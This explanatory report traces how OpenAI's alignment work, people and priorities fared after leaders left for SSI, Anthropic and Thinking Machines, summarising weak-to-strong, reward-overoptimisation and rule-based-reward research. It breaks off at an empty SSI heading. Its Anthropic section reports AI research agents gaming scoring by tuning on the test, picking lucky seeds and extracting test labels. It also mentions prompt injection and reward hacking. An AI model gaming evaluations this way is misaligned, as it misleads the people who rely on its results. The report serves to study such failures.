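# What became of alignment work when OpenAI leaders left for Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab

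## Who left OpenAI, and what it would mean for an alignment priority to survive

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and Thinking Machines Lab are American artificial intelligence companies that former senior OpenAI staff started. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its former chief scientist, announced SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines in early 2025, and several former colleagues joined her, including Barret Zoph, Lilian Weng and John Schulman. Both companies have raised a great deal of money. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, gave figures from The Economist in October 2026 that put the reported valuations at $32 billion for SSI and $12 billion for Thinking Machines.

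Some of these people had led OpenAI's work on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Capability work is research meant to enable a model to do more, regardless of how it uses that ability. For example, teaching a model to repair more kinds of software bugs improves its capability, while teaching it to repair the bug its user asked about without quietly deleting the test that exposed it improves its alignment.

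The departures left OpenAI to work out who would now do its alignment work. It was also unclear whether that work, or the priority OpenAI had promised to give it, had left with the people. Of the six best-known people who left, only Sutskever, Schulman and Weng were alignment leaders; Murati, Zoph and Levy were not.

### The Superalignment team and the board crisis

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes the problem as how to make AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. Existing methods relied on people judging what a model had done, and Sutskever and Leike argued that these methods would fail once people could no longer judge it. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems, and OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power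 it had already secured. Other groups at the company kept working on the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT, including misuse, bias and disinformation.

Four months later the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the removal with three independent directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Murati became interim chief executive for a few days, hundreds of employees threatened to quit, and Altman soon returned. *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Sutskever publicly regretted his part within days, and that Toner and McCauley left the board. Observers at the time often read the episode as a fight over safety, but Fortune (2026) quoted Toner as later saying in court that there was no single cause but a pattern of behaviour, involving Altman's honesty and candour and his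 resistance to the board's oversight.

### The departures, May 2024 to February 2025

Sutskever left on 14 May 2024. In a message to staff that OpenAI (2024) published, Altman wrote that Sutskever was going to work on "something personally meaningful" and named Jakub Pachocki, until then director of research, as the new chief scientist. Sutskever made no complaint in his own post, and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build "safe and beneficial" artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can).

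Leike resigned within days and gave a very different account from Sutskever's. Fortune (2024) reported him saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Of the senior people who left, he made the clearest public link between his exit and the treatment of safety. He joined neither of the new companies, but went to Anthropic, a rival laboratory founded by people who had left OpenAI earlier.

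OpenAI then dissolved the Superalignment team, less than a year after creating it, and moved some members to other groups, according to Cyprus Mail (2024). The company said the work would continue within its research unit and under Schulman, another co-founder, who received the new title of head of alignment science (Gulf News, *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards*). On 28 May OpenAI (2024) listed him under that title on a new safety and security committee, alongside Weng, the head of safety systems.

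Sutskever announced SSI on 19 June. Levy came with him from OpenAI. Gross, a former AI executive at Apple, came from outside OpenAI and has since left SSI. Sutskever told reporters that he had chosen to leave OpenAI, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*.

Schulman followed, announcing his departure on 5 August, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Co-Founder John Schulman Joins Anthropic*. He had held the alignment title for less than three months. He said he was moving to Anthropic to deepen his focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He also wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research, as Leike's exit might have led people to assume, and that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area".

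Later that month Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned in April, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had worked on the long-term safety of AGI at OpenAI and about 16 remained. He thought they were "sort of individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, though he could not speak for everyone's reasons. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company was proud of its safety record and its scientific approach to risk. Kokotajlo's numbers are one former employee's estimate, and he was a critic by then. Goldman listed seven researchers besides Schulman who had left, which supports the trend but doesn't confirm the exact fraction.

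On 25 September Murati resigned, and Altman announced the same day that Zoph and the chief research officer, Bob McGrew, were leaving too. Murati said she wanted "to create the time and space to do my own exploration." O'Brien (2024) reported in *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving* that Altman described the three decisions as independent and amicable. Murati's farewell letter, which Shacknews reprinted in *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati is leaving the AI company* (2024), praised the staff for, among other things, moving safety research from theory into practical use.

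Weng, by then vice president of research and safety, had her last day on 15 November. In a post quoted in AINews' *OpenAI Loses Key Safety Researcher Lilian Weng Amid Leadership Changes*, she wrote that after almost seven years she felt ready to "reset and explore something new" and had very high confidence in the Safety Systems team she was leaving. She did not say where she was going, but she later joined Murati.

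The last move came in February 2025, when Schulman left Anthropic after about five months. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*, reported his destination from two people with first-hand knowledge, but his reason for leaving and his role at the new company were unclear. The startup, which did not yet have a public name, had already hired Jonathan Lachman, OpenAI's former head of special projects, Christian Gibson from its supercomputing team, and Mario Saltarelli, who had managed its IT. None of those OpenAI jobs was in alignment. Some of the early recruits have since left Thinking Machines.

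### Who had led alignment or safety work

| Person | Post at OpenAI | Led alignment or safety work? | Left OpenAI | Went to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, co-lead of the Superalignment team | Yes | May 2024 | SSI |
| John Schulman | Head of alignment science, earlier a leader of post-training | Yes, for under three months under that title | August 2024 | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines |
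| Lilian Weng | Head of safety systems, then vice president of research and safety | Yes, mainly safeguards for OpenAI's own models | November 2024 | Thinking Machines |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | No | September 2024 | Thinking Machines |
| Barret Zoph | Vice president of research (post-training) | No | September 2024 | Thinking Machines |
| Daniel Levy | A colleague of Sutskever's; Hetzner gives no title | Nothing in the accounts of SSI's founding points to it | By June 2024 | SSI |

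The entries for Zoph and Schulman are less clear-cut than a yes or no. Zoph worked on post-training, the stage at which developers turn a model that has learned from a mass of text into an assistant that follows instructions. One of its main tools is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI called this an alignment technique in 2023. So Zoph, whose exact title comes from Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup*, ran a group that used alignment methods every day to improve a product. Schulman had done the same kind of work before he took over alignment science. CRN's *OpenAI Co-Founder Jumps To AI Rival Anthropic To 'Gain New Perspectives'* says he helped lead the post-training team and tuned the models behind ChatGPT. Going by their titles, it is fair to count Schulman as an alignment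 leader and not Zoph, but their daily work may have been more alike than the titles suggest.

Weng's group built safeguards around the models OpenAI was shipping. Johannes Heidecke, who succeeded her as head of safety systems, worked on model alignment, rewards that score a model against written rules, and tests for dangerous abilities, according to The Next Web. This is alignment work on existing systems, while Sutskever's team was working on systems that did not exist yet. Thinking Machines therefore gained a leader from the product side of OpenAI's safety work, and SSI gained the co-lead of the long-range side.

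### What they have said since under oath

The farewell posts are weak evidence of anyone's motives. Departing executives tend to be polite, and when Sutskever left, OpenAI had a policy that could cancel former employees' equity if they criticised the company. The policy may or may not have shaped his wording, but he had a lot to lose. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) put his stake at about $7 billion in May 2026. OpenAI dropped the policy the week after he left, before Schulman, Murati and Weng departed, so their warm words deserve somewhat more credit.

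Better evidence came from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that put both founders under oath. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit purpose. The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI in May 2026, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The case was mainly about whether OpenAI had broken promises to Musk, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman had been honest with his colleagues.

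Sutskever testified in a deposition on 1 October 2025 that he left OpenAI because he had "a big new vision" and a new company seemed a better place to pursue it. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* (2025) reported that he also said he had founded SSI to do "a new and different kind of research" and declined to elaborate. This fits his 2024 statements about a personally meaningful project. In giving these reasons, he did not claim that OpenAI had neglected alignment.

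In court on 11 May 2026, Sutskever confirmed that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, and that he had written the board a memo alleging a "consistent pattern of lying". He said Altman's conduct was not conducive to any grand goal, including the creation of safe AGI. He therefore already distrusted Altman in July 2023, when he took on the Superalignment team and its pledge of computing power. Yet in his farewell post of May 2024 he expressed confidence that OpenAI would reach safe AGI under Altman's leadership. Both statements can't have been his full view. The testimony is more credible, since he gave it under penalty of perjury and while he still owned a large share of the company he was criticising. But it is a complaint about honesty among executives, and he did not present it as his reason for founding SSI. He came closest to discussing alignment when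 he called the Superalignment team's work the most important at OpenAI "for the long term", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

Murati's recorded testimony, which the court heard on 6 May 2026, was similar. She said Altman had told different people opposite things, had undermined her as technology chief and was "creating chaos". She had still wanted him to stay as chief executive because she feared that OpenAI would fall apart (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)). She stayed for ten months after his return, so it is hard to treat these complaints as the hidden reason she left.

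One part of it does concern safety directly. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman had misinformed her about whether a new model needed review by OpenAI's deployment safety board, the internal body that examined models before release. Sutskever's memo to the board had a section on what looks like the same episode. But in his deposition, Sutskever said that the screenshots in that section all came from Murati, that he had not checked the story with the other executive involved, and that he had since learned how much first-hand knowledge matters. Both accounts therefore rest on Murati's word, and she now runs a competitor of OpenAI.

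### People, programme and priority

Someone who says that alignment work "moved" from OpenAI to a new company may mean that the people who did it moved, that the programme moved, or that the priority did. An alignment programme is a set of research questions and methods that a group pursues over years. An alignment priority is the weight a company gives alignment against other goals when it assigns staff and computing power and makes release decisions. Any one of these can survive a departure or a reorganisation without the others.

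The Superalignment team is an example of alignment researchers staying at OpenAI without their work getting priority. Through the winter of 2023–24 its leaders and researchers were in their posts and working on the programme. But a week after Sutskever resigned, Fortune (2024) reported that, according to half a dozen people who knew the team's work, it never received the promised 20% of computing power. The team drew on OpenAI's ordinary computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and got far less. One of these people said that nobody had ever fixed how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant a fifth of the secured total in each of four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until a large final instalment. Leike also wrote after resigning that his group had been struggling for computing resources.

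Schulman, who was in a position to know, described the leaders as committed, but both accounts can be true. A company can invest heavily in alignment and still give too few resources to the team it made a promise to. On whether that team got its 20%, the six sources are stronger evidence than Schulman's general compliment because they agree with one another and with Leike, who spoke under his own name. Their anonymity is a weakness, but Leike's statement partly makes up for it.

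A research programme can also continue without the company that started it. When Leike joined Anthropic, he announced that his new team would work on "scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization, and automated alignment research", according to a post quoted in Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Launches Security Committee Amid Ongoing Criticism* (2024). Scalable oversight means finding ways for people to supervise AI work they could not check unaided. Weak-to-strong generalization means training a stronger model on a weaker one's labels, as a stand-in for humans supervising something smarter than themselves. OpenAI's July 2023 plan had included scalable oversight, an automated researcher, and the more general problem of how supervision carries over to tasks that people can't check. According to Kokotajlo, some of the researchers who stayed at OpenAI moved to teams where they could pursue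 similar projects. By the summer of 2024, parts of the programme were therefore continuing at Anthropic and OpenAI, rather than at SSI or Thinking Machines.

Outsiders can look for different traces of each of the three. For people, they can check staff lists, job titles and the names on published papers. These are easy to find, but it is also easy to read too much into them, because people can change subject when they change employer. Schulman's title at OpenAI had "alignment" in it, and he went to Anthropic to do more of that work. When he joined Murati's company in February 2025, nobody outside it could say what he would do there.

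Evidence that a research programme has survived includes papers, code, test sets and job advertisements that take up the same questions and build on the same methods. A company may have reasons to keep its results private, so a lack of papers is weaker evidence that the programme ended than published papers are that it continued.

Priority is the hardest to see. The best signs are sacrifices the company has made, such as delivering a share of computing power or staff that it had promised in a form others can check, or delaying or narrowing a release because of a test result. It also helps to know who has the authority to stop a release, and whether that person has ever used it. Organisation charts are weaker evidence. The Next Web reported in 2026 that OpenAI had placed its safety teams under a research executive for the second time in less than two years. That could be integration or a demotion,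 and the chart alone doesn't show which.

It is also hard to say whether OpenAI's alignment priority survived at the two new companies, because the evidence about computing power suggests that the priority, announced in July 2023, had never taken full effect by the time Sutskever left. He could take with him his conviction that alignment work mattered most and whatever he had learned about doing it. But he and Murati would have to establish from scratch the work's claim on staff, computing power and release dates, at companies where they, rather than Altman, decided how much priority it got.

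## The alignment work they led at OpenAI, and where it visibly continued

The alignment leaders who left OpenAI had worked on two different problems. Sutskever and Leike's Superalignment team studied how people could train a system whose work they could not judge. Schulman and Weng worked mainly on models whose answers people can judge, and on how to train on those judgments without distorting them. Both groups published papers, so outsiders can follow the work up to 2026 and see who continued it.

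### The Superalignment plan

Sutskever and Leike proposed an indirect route. Their team would first build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good as a person at alignment research. It would then run that system on vast amounts of computing power to help align the more capable systems that came next. In July 2023 OpenAI split the work on the first automated researcher into three jobs:

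- Train it on tasks that people find hard to evaluate. Other AI systems would help with the evaluation, and the team would study how models carry human supervision over to tasks that people can't supervise.
- Validate the result, with automated searches for bad behaviour and for problems in the model's internals.
- Stress-test the whole process by training misaligned models on purpose and confirming that the team's methods caught the worst of them.

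The deadline for the four-year goal was July 2027. According to a footnote, solving the problem included producing evidence that convinced the machine learning and safety community, so a solution that a company kept to itself would not have counted.

Much of the plan came from Leike. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), the alignment team he already ran aimed to train AI systems with human feedback, to train them to help people evaluate, and to train them to do alignment research. Leike said that most of that team joined the new one. Sutskever had now made alignment his core research focus. When the two men left OpenAI, Leike, who had been running this programme, went to Anthropic, and Sutskever, who had turned to alignment more recently, went to SSI.

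### The promised computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The wording left the company more room than it first appears. "Secured to date" fixed the amount as of that month, so it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more chips. The announcement introduced the Superalignment team and the 20% together, but further down it assigned the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, which OpenAI expected many teams to work on. OpenAI could therefore have counted other teams' work toward the pledge.

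Between quarterly budgets, OpenAI researchers could ask for extra capacity, called "flex" compute. Executives routinely rejected the team's flex requests, according to sources in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the Fortune article that reported the shortfall. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

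This is the most direct link between the head of Thinking Machines and the fate of the Superalignment team, and it rests on anonymous sources. Their accounts suggest that Murati helped set the team's actual priority, which was lower than the announced one. They don't show that she thought the work unimportant, since a chief technology officer has to divide scarce chips among teams that all want more, and Kahn's sources did not describe what she argued for.

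Five of the sources said the trouble got worse after the board fired Altman in November 2023, while one said the team had lacked computing power from the start. The sources also said that after that Thanksgiving, Sutskever had no access to the team's work and played no part in directing it. So Leike led the team alone for more than half of its existence, without the one colleague who had the standing to win arguments over chips.

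A specific figure appeared only in 2026. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of OpenAI in The New Yorker on 6 April. According to Tech Brew, they claimed that the team got only about 1–2% of the computing power, on the oldest hardware. That fits Kahn's "far less" than 20%. It would also fit a plan to deliver most of the total in the fourth year, but the team did not last that long. The reporting doesn't establish whether OpenAI as a whole has spent the promised 20% on the problem.

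### Weak-to-strong generalization

The team's best-known result came out in December 2023. Nobody can yet test how people would supervise a superhuman model, because there isn't one to supervise. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a substitute, with a small language model in the role of the human and a much larger one in the role of the superhuman system. For each task they did the following:

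1. They trained a small model on correct answers. This *weak supervisor* then labelled new examples and got some of them wrong.
2. They trained a large model, the *strong student*, on those flawed labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score, the *strong ceiling*, estimates the best that the large model can do on the task.

If the student only copies its supervisor, it will score about as badly as the supervisor. If the labels merely point it towards a task it has already half learned from its pretraining text, it may do better. Burns and colleagues measured this with the performance gap recovered (PGR):

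$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right and the strong ceiling is 90%. A student that scores 75% has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, or half of the gap. The fraction is 0 for a student that scores 60%, the same as its supervisor, and 1 for a student that scores 90%.

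The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Students almost always beat their supervisors, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task. On 22 standard language tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student, and close to none of it when the supervisor was tiny. On the third task, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. This result is discouraging because the task is the closest of the three to how companies align their models.

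Some simple changes helped. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's own confident predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. In chess, it helped to have a small model supervise a slightly larger one, which then supervised a larger one still. On the ChatGPT task, first training the student on the text of the conversations, without the preference labels, raised PGR by about 10–20%. Also using the correct answers to decide when to stop training brought it to 30–40%, but they called this cheating, since nobody would have those answers for a superhuman model.

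Burns and colleagues also explained why the effect might not last. With unlimited data, the student should learn to imitate its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, and PGR should fall to zero. Large students trained by much smaller supervisors started well and then got worse, often before they had gone through the data once. They gave two other reasons why their results may overstate how well the method works. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people will say, so they may copy human mistakes more easily than these students copied a small model's mistakes. And the pretraining text already contained human answers to many of the tasks, whereas superhuman skills may not appear in any text. The researchers described their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them.

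Kahn overstated the paper's result in describing it as getting a weaker model to control a stronger one. The experiments measured how many test questions the stronger model answered correctly, and they gave it no chance to resist.

Sutskever and Leike are two of the paper's twelve authors, but neither is among its ten primary authors. Schulman is named only in the acknowledgements, and Weng and Murati are not named at all. Of the two new companies, only SSI has a founder who co-wrote this paper.

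Later theory has mostly confirmed that the supervisor matters. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's errors and traces the main limits to the weak supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor needs to be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, and developers should stop training before the student fits the supervisor's mistakes. The first condition is awkward for the method's original purpose, because people would need to be decent judges of superhuman work before the method could improve on their judgment.

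The group also worked on automated interpretability, which uses AI to work out what is going on inside a model. Burns and colleagues cite a 2023 OpenAI post on this, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, with Sutskever and Leike among its ten authors. Another line of work was critique, in which one model points out flaws in another's output so that a person can judge it better. Burns and colleagues saw critique as complementary to their own approach, because critique improves the supervision, while they wanted good results from supervision that stays poor.

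### Over-optimising a model of human preferences

Schulman was publishing on alignment well before it was part of his job title. His main contribution to the field concerns a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback that can appear even when people's judgments are sound. People cannot rate every answer a model produces in training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and then train the first model to score highly with it. The reward model makes mistakes, and with enough training the first model learns to exploit them, so its score keeps rising while its answers get worse.

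To measure this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more human judgments than they could afford. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained much smaller reward models, the imperfect proxies, on its rankings of 100,000 pairs of answers. Then they optimised against the proxies and tracked the large model's scores.

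One of their two ways of optimising is simple to describe. The model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The true score then follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would normally write. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) α captures the early benefit of optimising and β the damage that builds up later. The score peaks at *d* = α/2β and falls after that.

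Again using invented values, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks at 1.0 when *d* is 2, which under their formula for *d* corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. If the proxy picks the best of about 22,000, *d* rises to 3 and the true score drops to 0.75, because the extra selection favors answers that the proxy overrates. Choosing the best of six would give the same true score.

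The formula for reinforcement learning was similar but included a logarithm. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it also fit data up to *n* = 60,000 that they had not used to choose it. Larger proxy reward models and more preference data reduced over-optimisation. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but did not over-optimise more. A common safeguard, a penalty on moving too far from the starting model, worked no better than stopping early, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

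Using a reward model as a stand-in for people is also the study's main weakness, because a reward model is more consistent than they are. The study left open the practical question of how the curve changes with the amount of preference data. Four years later, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls the study the closest empirical forerunner of its own work and points to the same gap.

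Burns and colleagues left for future work the question of whether a reward model trained on weak labels would hold up under this kind of optimisation. Leo Gao was an author of both papers.

### Written rules

Weng's safety group faced a more everyday problem, which was that paid raters fall back on their own habits when their instructions for comparing answers are vague. In one OpenAI experiment, some raters preferred replies to people at risk of self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help someone in another country. Correcting this required collecting new data.

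Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, replaced much of this human labelling with explicit rules. They broke the behaviour they wanted into small statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's values". A language model acting as grader estimates how likely each statement is to be true. Rules then say which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable for a given kind of request. When a user asks for something the model should refuse, for example, a brief apology with a clear refusal ranks above a refusal that lectures the user. A simple weighted sum turns the grader's estimates into a number, which is added to the ordinary reward during training:

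$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpfulness}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

Here each φ is one of the grader's estimates, and each *w* is its weight. The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand, to tune the grader's instructions.

They reported a combined score for safety and usefulness of 97.1, against 91.7 for a model trained on human safety feedback. The method beat that model mostly by refusing fewer harmless requests. A third model, trained only to be helpful, scored 95.8, so the method's lead over a model with no safety feedback was small. The method also needs a capable grader. The smallest model they tried as grader judged the statements correctly 44% of the time, and the largest 94%. Rules like these work when someone can say in advance what a good answer looks like and a grader can check for it, but nobody could do either for the work the Superalignment team worried about.

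Schulman and Weng are the last two of the paper's ten authors. When it came out in November 2024, Schulman had been at Anthropic for three months and Weng was in her last weeks at OpenAI, so it is evidence only of work they had already done.

A related problem is whose instructions a model should follow. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares language models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, because a model may follow orders in a web page or email as readily as its developer's. It proposes training models to defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict. It cites a 2023 text by Weng for the operating-system comparison, so her connection to the idea predates the paper. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) credits the 2024 work as the first attempt to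 solve the problem through training, using three levels of privilege on GPT-3.5. It extends the approach to five levels and penalizes worse violations more heavily. It also describes attacks that plant instructions in what a model reads as a weakness in nearly every setting where companies deploy these models, so the 2024 method did not fully solve the problem.

Both methods assume that somebody has already decided how the model should behave. Mu and colleagues took these policies as given and did not study how to write them. OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, a general statement of how its models should behave, in May 2024, the month it dissolved the Superalignment team. The draft set out broad objectives, firm rules and default behaviours, along with a chain of command for conflicting instructions, which is a plain-language version of the instruction hierarchy.

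Model specifications have since become a subject of research, and not only at OpenAI. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported that researchers had tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI on more than 300,000 queries that force a choice between values. They found thousands of contradictions and ambiguities in the specifications. In May 2026 the blog described a method that teaches a model the content of its specification before the rest of its alignment training. Nothing ties either project to Schulman or Weng. The approach they helped develop had spread beyond OpenAI, so a later paper on specifications or rule-based rewards is poor evidence of where any one person's research programme went.

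### The programme at Anthropic

The Superalignment strand is easier to follow, because two of its authors carried it to a company that publishes a lot. Anthropic's blog lists 19 items for the first seven months of 2026 alone. Several of them match parts of the July 2023 plan closely, but so does work that Anthropic had published before Leike arrived in May 2024:

| Part of the 2023 plan | Anthropic's work before Leike joined | Anthropic's work since |
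|---|---|---|
| Supervising tasks people can't check | *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (2022) | *Unsupervised Elicitation* (2025), *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026) |
| Automated search for bad behaviour | Tests that language models write (2022) | Auditing agents and the Petri tool (2025) |
| Problems in a model's internals | *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) | *Activation Oracles* (2025) |
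| Deliberately misaligned models | *Sleeper Agents* (2024) | *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), *AuditBench* (2026) |
| An automated alignment researcher | None on the blog | *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026) |

Anthropic was therefore already working on most of the plan as well. The two parts that came most clearly from OpenAI are weak-to-strong generalization and the automated researcher, and in April 2026 Anthropic published a study that combined them.

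In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents. Their co-authors include Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who was a primary author of the 2023 paper. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's model, each worked in a separate environment, proposed training methods, ran experiments and shared results on a common forum. They tried to raise the PGR of a small open-weight model supervised by an even smaller one. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% of the gap on a set of chat preferences. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

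The 97% figure should be discounted because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test. They also cheated. Some picked lucky random seeds, and some recovered test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching how the score changed. On a coding task, agents ignored the supervisor and ran the code to see whether it worked. The researchers had predicted none of this. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the company detected and disqualified such entries.

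Results on tasks the agents had not worked on are better evidence. The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, while their second-best recovered 75% on mathematics and made coding worse. Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and got no significant improvement. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% on the chat data, well below the best. So a good method did not carry over to a production model, and the best one remains untested there.

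The study by Wen and colleagues shares two authors with the 2023 paper. The researchers use the same measure, adapt the original diagram, and plot the 2023 method as a baseline. They also release their code and data, and report a failed transfer and a list of embarrassing shortcuts. Readers can trace what the researchers kept from OpenAI and what they changed, such as allowing methods that do not depend on generalization.

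In August 2026 Anthropic researchers extended the work on the automated researcher in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which cites Sutskever and Leike's 2023 plan in its opening sentence. They had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models and scored the results on public tests. Two of the ten, prompt injection and reward hacking, belong to the second OpenAI strand. The agents closed 79% of the gap to a perfect score on prompt injection, the attack that the instruction hierarchy targets, and 96% on reward hacking, in which a model exploits a proxy for its goal. They closed only 26% on sycophancy, where a model gives way to a user's mistaken belief. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on larger models.

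Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas, and the agents' best methods beat the researchers' proposals. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents, which had up to 48 hours to test and revise their methods, while the researchers had no chance to do so.

The most ambitious trial was also the closest to the 2023 proposal. Anthropic had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, repair an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Anthropic says the method was about 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment procedure, but that procedure has to address far more than the ten failures this trial measured. The company had not checked whether the gains would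 survive heavy further training on other tasks. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of about 1,600 agent transcripts.

In one respect, the 2026 work avoids the problem the Superalignment team set out to solve. Sutskever and Leike wanted an automated researcher for when people could no longer tell good work from bad. Chen and colleagues chose these ten failures partly because public tests can score them, and they contrast them with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight. The agents have done well on tasks that can be scored, but they have also exploited the scoring when they could. Anthropic's researchers hope to progress to the harder tasks by finding supervision methods that work across many kinds of task, though the Sonnet 4 result suggests they still have work to do.

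### The work that stayed at OpenAI

OpenAI told the roughly 25 people left on the Superalignment team that it was reassigning them within the company. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that it had moved them into its broader research arm. He said this might help but agreed that critics had good reason to doubt the new structure would give safety enough priority. Researchers who work alongside the people training the next model may find it easier to influence that model, but they lose their own budget and a leader whose job is to defend it. By Kahn's account, the team had struggled to get computing power even when it had both.

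In their reply to Leike, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said they wanted "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing", and a strong focus on the models then in development. This new emphasis was closer to the work of Weng's group than to the Superalignment plan. There was also some continuity of staff in the rule-based work, since Weng's successor, Johannes Heidecke, had co-authored the rule-based rewards paper.

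OpenAI also kept enough alignment expertise to assess Anthropic's models in the first half of 2025, while Anthropic assessed OpenAI's. Anthropic published its findings that August. These assessments covered existing models. Outsiders have less evidence about long-range alignment work at OpenAI than at Anthropic, because OpenAI has no named team whose output they can track. Kokotajlo's 2024 remark that some former members had found similar projects elsewhere in the company remains one of the few direct accounts of where they went.

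When asked about safety again for the New Yorker investigation in April 2026, Altman said that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff" and that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew.

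## Safe Superintelligence: what it has said about safety and what it has shown

Anthropic, where Leike went, publishes much of its alignment research, but Sutskever's company, SSI, has published only a one-page statement of purpose, a few short posts and a joint announcement with the chip maker Nvidia. Outsiders have to rely on those texts, Sutskever's interviews and remarks by the company's investors to learn how SSI approaches alignment.

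### The founding statement

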